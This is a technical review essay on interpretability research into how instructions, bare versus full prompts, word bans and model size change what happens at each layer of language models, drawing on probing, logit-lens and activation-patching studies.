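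*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a firmer exception. In Pythia models, the logit lens settled on rare tokens later than on frequent ones, and the delay grew from 0.4 of 6 layers (about 7%) in the 70-million-parameter model to 7 of 24 layers (about 29%) in the 1.4-billion-parameter one. The tuned lens gave broadly similar gaps. Together with the family puzzles, this suggests that larger models may differ from smaller ones most in the gap in depth between easy and hard predictions, which a single effective depth per model would not show.

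On present evidence, the number of working layers reliably grows with model size because larger models usually have more layers. The share of layers before the switch to refinement stays nearly constant, at around 0.6 to 0.7 by the cosine measure in most of the Qwen2.5 comparisons. When added parameters only make the layers wider, the number of working layers stays almost unchanged. This supports one half of the original claim, that parameter count is a poor guide to what the deep layers do. Testing the other half requires experiments that hold the model fixed and change the instructions.

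## Bare prompts against full instructions, measured at every layer

In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) gave the same models the same items under bare prompts and under full instructions. They trained a probe on every layer to see where the right answer became readable. On easy classification tasks, the probes could read the answer about equally well under both kinds of prompt, so the bare prompts mainly kept the models from expressing it. On multiple-choice tasks, bare prompts also made the answer harder for the probes to read.

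They call the problem with a bare prompt underspecification. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, define this as leaving out essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. For example, a film review followed by "All in all, the film was" can properly continue with "positive", "great", "too long" or "a surprise". A researcher who counts only "positive" and "negative" will record the last three as failures, even though they are valid continuations.

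### Ten bare prompts and ten full ones

For each of seven datasets, Pecher and colleagues used ten bare prompts, which they call "minimal", and ten full "instruction" prompts. Three datasets ask for a classification: the sentiment of film reviews (SST2, two labels), the topic of news items (AG News, four) and the emotion in a short account (ISEAR, seven). The other four are multiple-choice: MMLU, the easy and hard parts of a science exam called ARC, and CommonsenseQA. Here are a bare and a full prompt for the same item, slightly shortened, with an invented review:

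| Task | Bare prompt | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | A slow start, but the last hour is wonderful. All in all, the film was | Decide whether the sentiment of the sentence is: negative or positive. Sentence: A slow start, but the last hour is wonderful. Sentiment: |
| Multiple choice | (question and options A to D) I think it is | Pick the best option and reply with only the corresponding letter. (question and options A to D) Answer: |

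The bare sentiment prompt mentions neither the task nor the labels, but the bare multiple-choice prompt does list the possible answers.

They tested five models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B. They scored the answers in two ways. The first took the most probable label token right after the prompt as the answer, however low its probability. The second let the model write up to 50 tokens and searched the text for exactly one label.

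This design comes from the paper's second version, from November 2026. The first version, from February, covered only the three Llama models and three of the datasets (SST2, AG News and MMLU). The two versions give different accounts of what the prompts do inside the model.

### What the prompts did to the outputs

On the multiple-choice tasks, accuracy varied by 20 to 30% across the ten bare wordings and by 2 to 3% across the ten full ones. Mean accuracy was about 3% higher with the full wordings. Both results could occur if most bare wordings worked nearly as well as full instructions and a few failed completely. For example, if nine bare wordings scored 57% and one scored 22%, the range would be 35 points, but the mean would be only 3.5 points below 57%.

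The bare MMLU prompts make this plausible. Three of the ten end after the question and options, with no cue that an answer should follow, so the most probable next token may not be an answer letter.

Under bare prompts the labels often had probabilities of only about $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$. Adding up the label probabilities in the February tables gives the share of all probability that went to permitted answers. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were:

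| Dataset | Bare | Full | Bare with examples | Full with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2.5% | 52.6% | 27.7% | 52.6% |
| MMLU | 7.5% | 21.5% | 42.1% | 26.9% |
| AG News | 0.06% | 32.5% | 41.2% | 32.5% |

In the last two columns, the prompt includes in-context examples, two solved items per label, before the item to be answered. These show the model the task, the labels and the format without describing them. On MMLU and AG News, examples after a bare prompt moved more probability to the labels than full instructions did.

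Adding examples also improved accuracy most consistently, with the largest gains and the largest drop in variation between wordings. It did about as well as calibration, a method that runs the prompt with an empty item, records which labels the model favours anyway, and corrects for that preference. Unlike calibration, adding examples doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. Combining the two helped little more than using either alone, which suggests that they fix the same problem.

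Switching from the base to the instruction-tuned version of a model raised accuracy by about 1 to 15% under bare prompts and 6 to 21% under full instructions, so full instructions help more when the model has already been trained to follow them. Instruction tuning changes the model's weights but adds no parameters.

When the models wrote free text, their accuracy with bare prompts was often no better than guessing because they continued the review or article. Those scores were therefore little evidence of whether they could judge the sentiment. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) show in *Flaw or Artifact?* how much results can depend on the scoring method. They tried twelve prompt wordings on seven models. On the hard part of ARC, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90% across the wordings when they compared the probabilities of the answer options. When they let the model write an answer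 and had another language model judge it, accuracy stayed near 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Human annotators also checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 of these questions, and for 86% of the questions they gave the same verdict under all twelve wordings.

Their prompts all asked for an answer, so they were less bare than Pecher and colleagues' barest prompts. Even so, part of the variation that people attribute to the prompt probably comes from scoring that misses correct answers given in an unexpected form.

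A longer list of requirements isn't always better, either. Yang, Shi and colleagues tested models on product descriptions, travel advice and code explanations. The models reliably met 41.1% of the requirements that the prompt left out, and 70.7% of the omitted requirements about format. They met omitted requirements less consistently from one prompt to another than stated ones. But as a prompt listed more requirements, up to 19, accuracy on the stated ones fell by as much as 19%. The full instructions in Pecher and colleagues' tests state one task and a short set of labels, so their benefits may not extend to a prompt with twenty rules.

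### Label probability as a sign of a good prompt

Pecher and colleagues suggest judging a prompt by the probability it gives the labels. Across prompts, this probability correlated with accuracy at 0.757 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.532 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.337 for Llama 2 13B. In the February version, they also split each format's prompts into those with below-average and above-average label probability. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the low-probability prompts, then the high-probability ones.

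| Model | Prompts | SST2 | MMLU | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Bare | 76.0 / 85.5 | 24.2 / 45.5 | 53.5 / 72.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Full | 62.0 / 84.3 | 43.2 / 45.5 | 33.9 / 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bare | 61.8 / 74.2 | 22.4 / 52.7 | 65.9 / 75.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full | 79.0 / 87.0 | 56.1 / 57.2 | 56.2 / 65.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | Bare | 68.0 / 78.8 | 22.9 / 47.5 | 49.8 / 65.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | Full | 60.9 / 78.8 | 39.0 / 42.7 | 45.7 / 51.9 |

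High-probability prompts did better than low-probability ones in every comparison, though only slightly on MMLU with full instructions. On MMLU, the low-probability bare prompts scored at or below the 25% expected from guessing. Full instructions raised these scores above chance but helped the high-probability prompts much less. With those prompts, the 8B model gained 4.5 points, the 3B gained nothing, and the 13B lost almost 5.

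A higher label probability is a sign of better accuracy within a format, but not between formats. With the better bare prompts on AG News, Llama 3.1 8B gave each label an average probability of only about 0.0002 but still got 75% right. With the better full prompts, the label probability was about 500 times higher and accuracy was nine points lower. The model could therefore rank the labels well even when it was unlikely to write any of them. Random choices among the four possible topics would be right about 25% of the time, so the bare-prompt choices were not random, although Pecher and colleagues describe choices between such tiny probabilities as more or less random.

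Synonyms may explain some of the trouble with AG News. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that different words for the same answer, such as "computer" and "PC", share its probability, so a right answer can lose to a wrong one with fewer synonyms. The full prompts listed "technology" as the label for a class that covers both science and technology. The base 8B model gave that label an average probability of 0.03, compared with 0.08 to 0.11 for each of the other three.

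Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when such competition cannot matter. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the two most probable labels, the choice is safe whenever

$$1 - \sum_{\ell} P(\ell) < P(\ell_1) - P(\ell_2).$$

The left side is the total probability of all other tokens. If it is smaller than the gap between the top two labels, giving all of it to the runner-up would not change the winner. With two labels at 60% and 30%, the other tokens have 10% and the gap is 30 points, so the winner would stay the same. When the labels together have 0.06% of the probability, as on AG News with a bare prompt, the condition almost never holds.

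They also tested six older models and found that accuracy can fall as label probability rises. On MMLU, the correlation between the two across prompts was 1.00 for FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model of about 11 billion parameters, but -0.84 for OPT 30B, a base model. Listing the options raised the probability of the permitted answers in both models, but accuracy rose in FLAN-T5 and fell in OPT 30B.

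In another test, they removed the question and showed only the options. The models still put 67% of their probability on the options on average, though their accuracy was close to chance. Adding the question raised accuracy by about 12 points but the probability on the options by only 3. This suggests that the models mostly got the form of the answer from the list of options and used the question to choose among them. A rise in the probability on the options is therefore good evidence that a prompt has made the format clear, but much weaker evidence that the model has worked out the answer.

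### Where the answer becomes readable

To look beyond the model's output, Pecher and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and each prompt, using a training set as large as the test set.

In the November version, probes could read the labels from the middle layers onwards. The prompt made little difference in those layers on easy classification tasks. On multiple-choice tasks, probes did about 10% worse with bare prompts than with full ones.

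The February version concluded that underspecification mainly affects the final layers and the output, and affects the models' internal processing less. The November abstract calls for closer study of internal representations, and the introduction now reports that underspecification affects them too, making labels harder to read and less robust. The introduction still claims that models can complete the task internally whatever the prompt, which is too strong given the multiple-choice result.

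In the February data, full instructions already gave clearly better probe accuracy on MMLU in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The conclusion treated this as an exception, but with four multiple-choice datasets instead of one, it looks more typical of multiple-choice tasks.

The February version also reported that probe accuracy peaked around layer 20 and then fell nearly to chance in the last layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers (*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, 2026), so the peak would be at a relative depth of 0.63 in that model. Pecher and colleagues suggested that the representations become more complex near the output and that the harm from underspecification also occurs there.

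That explanation can hardly be right for the final layer. A model chooses between "positive" and "negative" by taking a weighted sum of the last layer's activations for each word and comparing the two sums, which is a linear classifier. With full instructions, it reached 79 to 87% on SST2 this way. Some linear classifier on the last layer must therefore do at least as well, provided it reads the same token position. If a fitted classifier drops to guessing, the fit has probably gone wrong and the information is still there, so the drop is poor evidence that deep layers destroy answers.

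### Failing to express an answer and failing to compute it

A model can score poorly because it never worked out the answer, or because it did but didn't write it in the expected form. The output score can't distinguish these cases, but a probe on the layers can, at least in principle. If the output is poor and the probe does well, the model probably had the information and failed to express it. If the probe also does poorly, the prompt may have affected the computation itself.

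By this test, a model given a bare prompt on an easy classification task mostly fails to express what it already represents. This is the best support so far for the idea that a constraint brings out something already present. But the probe may succeed on these tasks even if the model does very little. Words such as "wonderful" and "dull" are strong clues to a review's sentiment, and a trained classifier can learn to use them. In the February results, probes on SST2 and AG News already did quite well in the lower layers, before the model had processed the text much.

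Multiple choice is a better test because an option's letter is connected to its content only by its place in the list. The model has to find the right option and link it to its letter. A loss of about 10% suggests that, without a clear request, the models sometimes don't complete these steps by the point where the probe reads them. They might still complete the steps later, while writing, which could be why Hua and colleagues found such stable accuracy in written answers.

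Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, tested these steps by reordering the options so that the right answer moved from A to B, then copying activations at the last token from one run into the other. In the 32-layer Olmo 7B Instruct, copying the output of layer 24 switched the model's letter, while copying from most earlier layers did not. Attention was mainly responsible for the change. Later layers then raised the probability of the chosen letter, with the largest increases at layers 26 and 29.

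Layer 24, which they call a middle layer, is at 75% of the depth and so lies in the deep half. When they labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen2.5 1.5B sometimes favoured the usual A to D at first and switched to the required letters only in late layers. So in this task the deep half both selects the answer and puts it into the required form. But all their prompts made the format clear, so the experiment does not show what happens with a bare prompt.

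### How far to trust the probes

Pecher and colleagues call their method linear probing, but the November version uses a classifier with an RBF kernel, which is not linear. It compares two activation vectors $h$ and $h'$ by their distance:

$$K(h, h') = \exp(-\gamma\,\|h - h'\|^2)$$

The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\gamma$. A classifier built on such similarities can draw curved boundaries between labels, so it can find patterns that a linear probe would miss. The November layer results are therefore hard to compare with those in the February version, which used ridge regression, a linear method. The model's own output step may also be unable to read a label that the November classifier can. These problems affect the gap between bare and full prompts less than the absolute scores, because both kinds of prompt are scored with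 the same kind of classifier.

It is also unclear whether full instructions help because of what they ask or only because they add text. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) tested this in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* by comparing prompts for the right task with prompts for other tasks and strings of random words, such as "Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale?". They probed the last two layers of BERT and RoBERTa and the last layer of GPT-2, all small, older models. More relevant prompts did not consistently give higher probe accuracy, and random words sometimes improved it.

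The differences were often tiny. On film reviews, one score of how well BERT's last-layer vectors group by label was 88.42 without a prompt, 88.48 with random words and 88.56 with sentiment prompts. A small advantage for full instructions on a classification task may therefore mean nothing. A loss of 10% on multiple choice is harder to dismiss, but a random-word control in the larger models would strengthen the evidence.

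Pecher and colleagues changed nothing inside the models, which is the biggest gap in their study. They did not, for example, patch middle-layer activations from full-instruction runs into bare-prompt runs. Without such a test, we can't tell whether the model ever uses a label that can be read from its activations. There may also be no prompt that brings the label out, since *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) found that prompting does not always give access to what probes can decode about complex analogies.

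### From 3 to 13 billion parameters

Pecher and colleagues didn't analyse size as a factor, although their models differ more than fourfold in parameter count. Accuracy doesn't consistently rise or fall with size. With full instructions, the better MMLU prompts gave 45.5% accuracy for the 3B model, 57.2% for the 8B and 42.7% for the 13B. In the February layer results for MMLU, probes on the 3B model scored up to 15% lower than those on the 8B, and probes on the 13B scored close to chance.

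The benefit of full instructions does not follow model size either. On AG News, full instructions did worse than bare prompts in all five models, including the two 4B ones. Pecher and colleagues name the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, and the largest, Llama 2 13B, as cases where full instructions also fell short on the other classification tasks.

These results don't show that parameter count is unimportant, because the largest model is also the oldest. Llama 2 is a generation behind Llama 3 and had different training. The two 4B models come from other companies. The models also differ in depth. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* lists 36 layers for Qwen3 4B but only 32 for the larger Llama 3.1 8B. Any two of the five models differ in at least one of these ways, so no comparison between them isolates the effect of parameter count.

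In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 17 instruction-tuned models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, with and without a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's text. They counted a layer as changed if the similarity between its activations in the two runs fell below 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, format instructions changed 44.5% of layers on average and personas such as a Shakespearean actor changed 50.3%, compared with 4.9% for near-empty prompts.

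These changes affected the output in at least one test. In 16 of the 17 models, restoring the no-prompt activations in the five most changed layers altered the format of answers to coding questions more than restoring them in the five least changed layers. Instructions can evidently affect layers well before the output, though which layers carry out which instruction is a separate question.

Among models of about 7 billion parameters, the share of changed layers ranged from 17.9% in Qwen2.5 to 68.8% in OLMo 2. In the 2B Gemma models, it rose from 33.3% in the first generation to 46.2% in the second. The second-generation 9B model had almost the same share, 45.2%. Comparing Llama 2 13B with Llama 3.1 8B therefore can't isolate the effect of size.

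Within one family, size had some effect. In Qwen2.5 the share rose from 3.6% at 1.5B to 18.8% at 14B, then barely moved, reaching 20.1% at 72B. The 1.5B and 7B models are equally deep, but the number of changed layers rose from one to five. Extra width therefore went with a wider effect of the prompt, even though it hardly moved the switch from building features to refining them. In the Llama models the share kept rising, from 35.7% at 3B to 64.2% at 70B, although these models also span two releases. Parameter count and prompting may thus work together, with an instruction changing more of the layers in larger models, at least up to a size that depends on the family.

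## Which layers carry out an instruction

Usama and Chang found that a format instruction changes nearly half of a model's layers, but many of those changes may have little to do with obeying it. To find the layers that carry out an instruction, researchers need one with a single effect that they can track from layer to layer. A ban on one word works well because the word's probability at each layer shows how far the ban has taken effect.

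### A forbidden word through 28 layers

*Semantic Gravity Wells* tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 questions with one-word answers. Each question was asked with and without a ban on the expected answer, such as "Do not use the word 'Paris'" for the capital of France. The paper's first version had errors in its lens readings and patching, so the numbers here come from the corrected version, in which every experiment was rerun.

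The likelier the answer was without the ban, the more often the ban failed. If $P_0$ is the word's probability without the ban, the model broke the ban in 5% of sampled answers when $P_0$ was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. The fitted curve is

$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76\,P_0}}.$$

Even at $P_0 = 1$ this gives only about 45%, so the ban usually works. Individual questions vary widely around the curve, though.

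In the logit lens readings, the forbidden word emerged only from layer 22 (of 0 to 27), about four-fifths of the way up, and successful and failed bans began to differ there. The word's probability rose until about layer 25 and then fell when the ban worked, but kept rising when it failed. For the questions with the highest $P_0$, the final probability was 0.22 where the ban worked and 0.86 where it failed. Without the ban, the same two groups of questions reached 0.93 and 0.94 and followed almost identical curves, so the word's probability without the ban did not predict which bans would fail.

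Even a successful ban, then, does not stop the forbidden answer from forming. The layers build it up and the last few push it back down. (Late layers sometimes do this to correct answers that nobody has banned.)

### What pushes the word up or down

The paper used direct logit attribution to see which parts of a layer were responsible. This method takes the update $u_l$ that an attention or feed-forward part adds at the last position, and works out how much it raises or lowers the logit of the forbidden word $X$:

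$$\text{push}_l(X) = \frac{\gamma \odot u_l}{\text{rms}(h_L)} \cdot W_U[X]$$

Here $W_U[X]$ is the word's row of the unembedding matrix, and $\gamma$ and $\text{rms}(h_L)$ reproduce the model's final normalisation. The pushes from all parts, plus that of the original token vector, add up to the word's final logit. At layer 27, for questions with a high $P_0$ and a ban, they were:

| Outcome | Attention | Feed-forward |
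|---|---|---|
| Ban worked | -1.2 | +9.7 |
| Ban failed | -0.8 | +12.4 |

The feed-forward part accounts for almost seven-eighths of the difference, and the paper holds it mostly responsible. But this only shows where the push happens, and the difference may begin elsewhere. A feed-forward part can act differently under the ban only if attention has brought different information to the last position, in the same layer or an earlier one.

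Telling the model not to use a word made that word more probable in 27% of the cases where the ban failed and 13% of those where it worked. Attention was a worse sign of failure, because the model attended to the forbidden word more than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

To test for causes, the paper used activation patching on 250 questions. In the run with the ban, it replaced the last position's residual stream with the one from the run without the ban, one layer at a time. The table shows how much each replacement changed the forbidden word's probability.

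| Stream replaced after layer | 0–17 | 18–19 | 20–23 | 24–25 | 26–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban worked | under 0.01 | +0.01 to +0.03 | +0.01 to +0.06 | +0.02 to +0.07 | +0.24 to +0.38 |
| Ban failed | under 0.01 | -0.01 to 0.00 | -0.05 to -0.14 | -0.14 to -0.15 | -0.11 to -0.14 |

Replacing the stream after layer 27, the last layer, necessarily produces the output the model would have given without the ban. After a replacement at layer 25, the two remaining layers restore at least four-fifths of the suppression, because they can still draw on earlier positions that hold information about the ban. So when a ban works, most of the suppression seems to happen in the last two layers, which agrees with the fall in the lens readings after layer 25.

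In the failures, by contrast, the negative numbers mean that the ban made the word more probable on average, and this increase was fully present in the stream by layer 24. Naming a word therefore seems to raise its probability at an earlier layer than the one where suppression takes effect. However, the patched questions were spread evenly over the range of $P_0$, so low-$P_0$ failures, where bans tend to backfire, made up a larger share of them than of the full set.

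Replacing only one layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10, so no single layer's attention accounts for the whole effect. The paper doesn't include the opposite replacement, from the run with the ban into the run without it, which would have tested whether the late stream is enough to impose the ban.

### How an instruction leaves its own words

Replacing the stream at the last position had no effect through layer 17 because the information about the ban was still at other positions. Those layers may still process the ban there. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, tested the positions of the instruction's own words. One of their prompts lists "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange" and asks for the value of "glyph". They replaced the activations at the word "glyph" with those from a prompt that asked for "fruit", and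 counted how often the answer changed from "sigma" to "orange".

In Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, this usually changed the answer in early layers but almost never did after a certain layer, called the "onset". In the 8B model, replacing activations at the last token had a weaker effect, and only after the onset. The onset varied between tasks and models, but two-step tasks did not shift it systematically.

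Pola and Balasubramanian interpret the onset as the point where the model stops reading the instruction and starts carrying it out. The high rate before the onset is unsurprising, since replacing a word's activations in the earliest layers amounts to changing the word in the prompt. But the experiment does show that, by the onset, other positions have already received the necessary information from the keyword.

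Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, found that a model forms a summary of the instruction at the instruction's last token, usually a full stop, before it reaches the item it has to work on. In OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they copied the activations at that token into a prompt that contained only the item, such as an animal's name, and measured how far the correct answer rose in the model's ranking.

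Copying two layers together helped more than the combined gains from copying each one separately. On the question of whether an animal can fly, layers 3 and 7 of the 16-layer model worked well as a pair but much less well individually. The many studies that patch one layer at a time can therefore miss a layer that matters only in combination with another.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced the strongest attention paths from the instruction's last token in the 1B models. The paths for different instructions went through nearly the same heads in the first two layers and different heads in later layers. They conclude that the summary determines which later heads process the item. The summary does not always form early, though. For an antonym task, most of the best three-layer combinations in the instruction-tuned models included one of the last two layers.

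A probe could distinguish the instructions with more than 98% accuracy even in base models. By this account, a base model already represents which task it has been given, and instruction tuning teaches it to use that information. This is a clear case of latent capability that further training brings out, though a better prompt might not.

### Extracting a task from attention heads

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, went further and extracted a task as a single vector that works without any instruction. They call it a function vector, a term from earlier work on prompts with solved examples. The extraction works like this:

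1. They run prompts that the model answers correctly, such as "Map a country to its capital city" followed by "Egypt", and average each attention head's output at the last token.
2. They replace the instruction with uninformative text, such as random tokens, a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for another task. They then insert one head's average output into this run. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer.
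3. They add up the average outputs of the 20 heads with the highest scores. This sum is the function vector.
4. They add the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way up, while the model processes "Egypt" with no instruction.

In symbols, with $\bar{a}_{lj}$ for the average output of head $j$ in layer $l$, the vector is

$$v = \sum_{(l,j)\,\in\,\text{top 20}} \bar{a}_{lj}.$$

Across about 50 simple tasks, adding the vector raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. With good written instructions, the instruction-tuned Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters reached 83 to 85%. The vector therefore reproduces much of the instruction's effect, but not all of it.

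In a test of every layer, the best place to add the vector was layer 11 of 28 in the tuned 3B model and layer 14 of 32 in the tuned 8B model, relative depths of 0.39 and 0.44. The layers above are therefore enough to carry out the task once the signal arrives, though the signal may not form at that depth, since the vector combines heads from several layers. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) used a different criterion and located task vectors in pretrained models at relative depths of 0.41 to 0.71.

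Davidson and colleagues also extracted vectors from prompts with ten solved examples. The top 20 heads for examples and the top 20 for instructions had seven in common in the 3B models and four in the 8B models. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average, so the overlap is more than chance, but most of the heads differ. In base models, the heads found only with instructions were on average several layers deeper than those found only with examples, while in the tuned models the two groups were at almost the same depth.

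Using both vectors together generally worked better than using one, which fits the common advice to give a model both an instruction and examples. But in some cases adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger signal rather than extra information.

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report much more overlap. They applied the logit lens to the output of individual heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept those whose top ten tokens included a word describing the task. For a question about a capital, one such head gave "cities". On average, 73% of these heads were active both when the prompt gave instructions and when it gave examples.

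The two results are compatible because they concern different heads. Davidson and colleagues selected the 20 heads that most raised the probability of the right answer. Yang, Li and colleagues selected heads by the meaning of their output, and a head had to qualify on only 10% of prompts. Most of the heads they show for simple word tasks are in the middle layers, 13 to 18 of 32.

Their study also suggests why some prompts fail. When asked who made the "Bluesmobile", a film car, the model sometimes gave the film's title, *The Blues Brothers*, instead of Dodge. The task heads were less active in such failures. When Yang, Li and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with scaled-up averages from successful prompts, some wrong answers became right, and later heads that retrieve facts supported the correct answer more strongly. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency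 when the prompt asked for its capital, did not have the same effect.

This is better evidence for latent capability than a probe can give, because the model produced the right answer with its weights unchanged. A weak task signal may also partly explain why the bare prompts that Pecher and colleagues tested do badly. But these heads account for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. The failing prompts lacked a signal in the middle layers, and the deep layers could do their part of the computation once they received it.

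### Rewordings that change the answer

If a weak or ambiguous signal can spoil an answer, a harmless rewording might too. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, made 677 pairs of grade-school maths problems by changing characters' names or number formats, such as "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model solved the original but not the reworded version. They used the logit lens to find the first layer at which the top token differed between the two versions. For 60 flips per model, they also tried to restore the right answer by copying activations from the original run, one layer at a time.

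| Model | Flips | First divergence, flipped pairs | First divergence, other pairs | Answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (32 layers) | 45.1% | layer 9.1 | layer 11.6 | 3 of 60 |
| Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | 33.5% | layer 13.0 | layer 14.7 | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (28 layers) | 28.8% | layer 17.2 | layer 19.5 | 0 of 60 |

Flipped pairs diverged at an average relative depth of about 0.28 in Mistral, 0.41 in Llama and 0.61 in Qwen. These figures are tentative because the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, and the first difference may be between two meaningless tokens. Pairs that did not flip also diverged, only about two layers later. Using the divergence layer to distinguish flipped pairs from others worked only 54 to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

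In Mistral, the difference between the two runs was about 1.7 times as large for flipped pairs as for stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the last layer. The rewording thus had an effect early on, and that effect grew through the later layers.

Han and colleagues conclude from the patching that Llama's failures pass through a narrow set of layers, while those of Mistral and Qwen are spread out. That is plausible, but Qwen's result of 0 of 60 could also mean that it needs several layers restored together, as Bigoulaeva and colleagues found for instructions. The zero is harder to interpret because, in another of Han and colleagues' tests, switching off the feed-forward part of at least one layer produced the right answer in 29 of the 60 Qwen failures. Some of those successes may be luck, since there were 28 layers to try for each problem.

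The study shows that models with nearly the same parameter count can respond very differently to the same rewording. All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the study can't measure the effect of size.

### Telling a model to think of a word

A prompt can also change the activations in a model's deep layers without changing the text it writes. In July 2026, researchers repeated an experiment first run on Anthropic's Claude models, this time with 14 open models. They asked each model to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "mirrors". To get a direction for each word, they prompted the model with "Tell me about mirrors", recorded the activations just before its reply and subtracted the average for other words. They then measured how closely the residual stream matched that direction at each layer while the model copied the sentence.

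When the models were told to think of the word, they all showed a match above the baseline, which came from unrelated words. When they were told not to, the match was close to the baseline but often slightly above it, so a trace of the word may remain. The difference between the two conditions generally appeared in the second half of the layers. The Qwen and Gemma models still copied the sentence correctly most of the time.

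The models ranged from about 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. To compare them, the researchers divided each model's peak gap by how much the gap varied between sentences. They found no clear trend with size in the Qwen 3 or Gemma 3 families, but caution that they tested too few models per family to rule one out. Size may affect what happens near the output. In the two largest Qwen models, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, the word's trace faded back to the baseline by the last layer, while in smaller ones it faded less clearly.

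The gap was much smaller when the prompt only mentioned the word in a positive or negative statement, so the instruction itself made a difference. But a match with a direction is only a correlation, so the experiment doesn't show that the model used the word for anything. Even very small models showed the effect, and the researchers suspect a simple mechanism in which "think about" marks the word as something to attend to.

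### Where a prompt enters, where it shows and whether size matters

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that covers the most stages of the process. They compared base Llama models with their instruction-tuned versions on six rules that a program can check, such as writing only in capitals or using no commas. They copied weights rather than activations, putting the tuned weights of one attention head or one neuron (a single unit of a feed-forward part) into the base model. They then measured how far this restored the internal direction associated with the rule.

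In the experiments on the capital-letters rule, neurons in early layers started the signal, attention heads in middle layers gathered it and passed it on, and neurons in later layers turned it into output. Disabling a few of the middle heads broke the behaviour, but restoring only those heads recovered little of it, while restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Adding the rule's direction to the base model worked best in middle-to-late layers, somewhat later than for the function vectors. This could be because a format rule leaves less to compute after the signal arrives than a question about a capital city does.

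These stages fit the other results. A prompt's effect seems to enter in the first half of the stack, where the model forms a task signal, and to become visible in the output much later (only in the last fifth for the banned word). But the order of the stages may depend on how it is measured. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that with solved examples in the prompt, the correct label overtook the other labels after a few layers, while the labels as a group overtook all other words only in deeper layers. Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues saw nearly the reverse, with the permitted answers coming first and the choice between them later.

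Sun and colleagues provide one of the few direct comparisons of model sizes. They traced the important middle heads to the neurons that feed them, and checked how many of those neurons they had also found by copying weights. The average overlap was 35% in the 3B model, 34% in the 8B and 37% in the 13B. This suggests that the arrangement is similar at each size, although they ran most of their detailed tests on the 3B model and the 13B belongs to an older generation.

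*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) reports a clearer dependence on size. Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on tasks with ten solved examples. They disabled either the function-vector heads or the induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, but the function-vector heads mattered increasingly more than the induction heads as model size grew. Because the tasks used solved examples, the study doesn't show that size has the same effect with written instructions.

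None of these studies shows that larger models carry out an instruction at a different relative depth, but few were designed to test this. Davidson and colleagues say they did not explore scaling, and the banned-word study used a single model. The evidence is stronger on what prompting does within a given model. A good prompt seems to bring out the deep layers' abilities largely by giving them a stronger task signal from the layers below.

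## One model set to low, medium and high reasoning effort

OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b take a line in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: low", that sets how much they reason in writing before they answer. Changing the level means changing one word and leaving everything else the same. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gives both models' accuracy at each level, so we can compare the effect of changing that word with the effect of using the larger model. The tests include AIME 2025, an edition of the competition mathematics test mentioned earlier, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

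| Test (accuracy, %) | 20b low | 20b medium | 20b high | 120b low | 120b medium | 120b high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 37.1 | 72.1 | 91.7 | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.8 | 66.0 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
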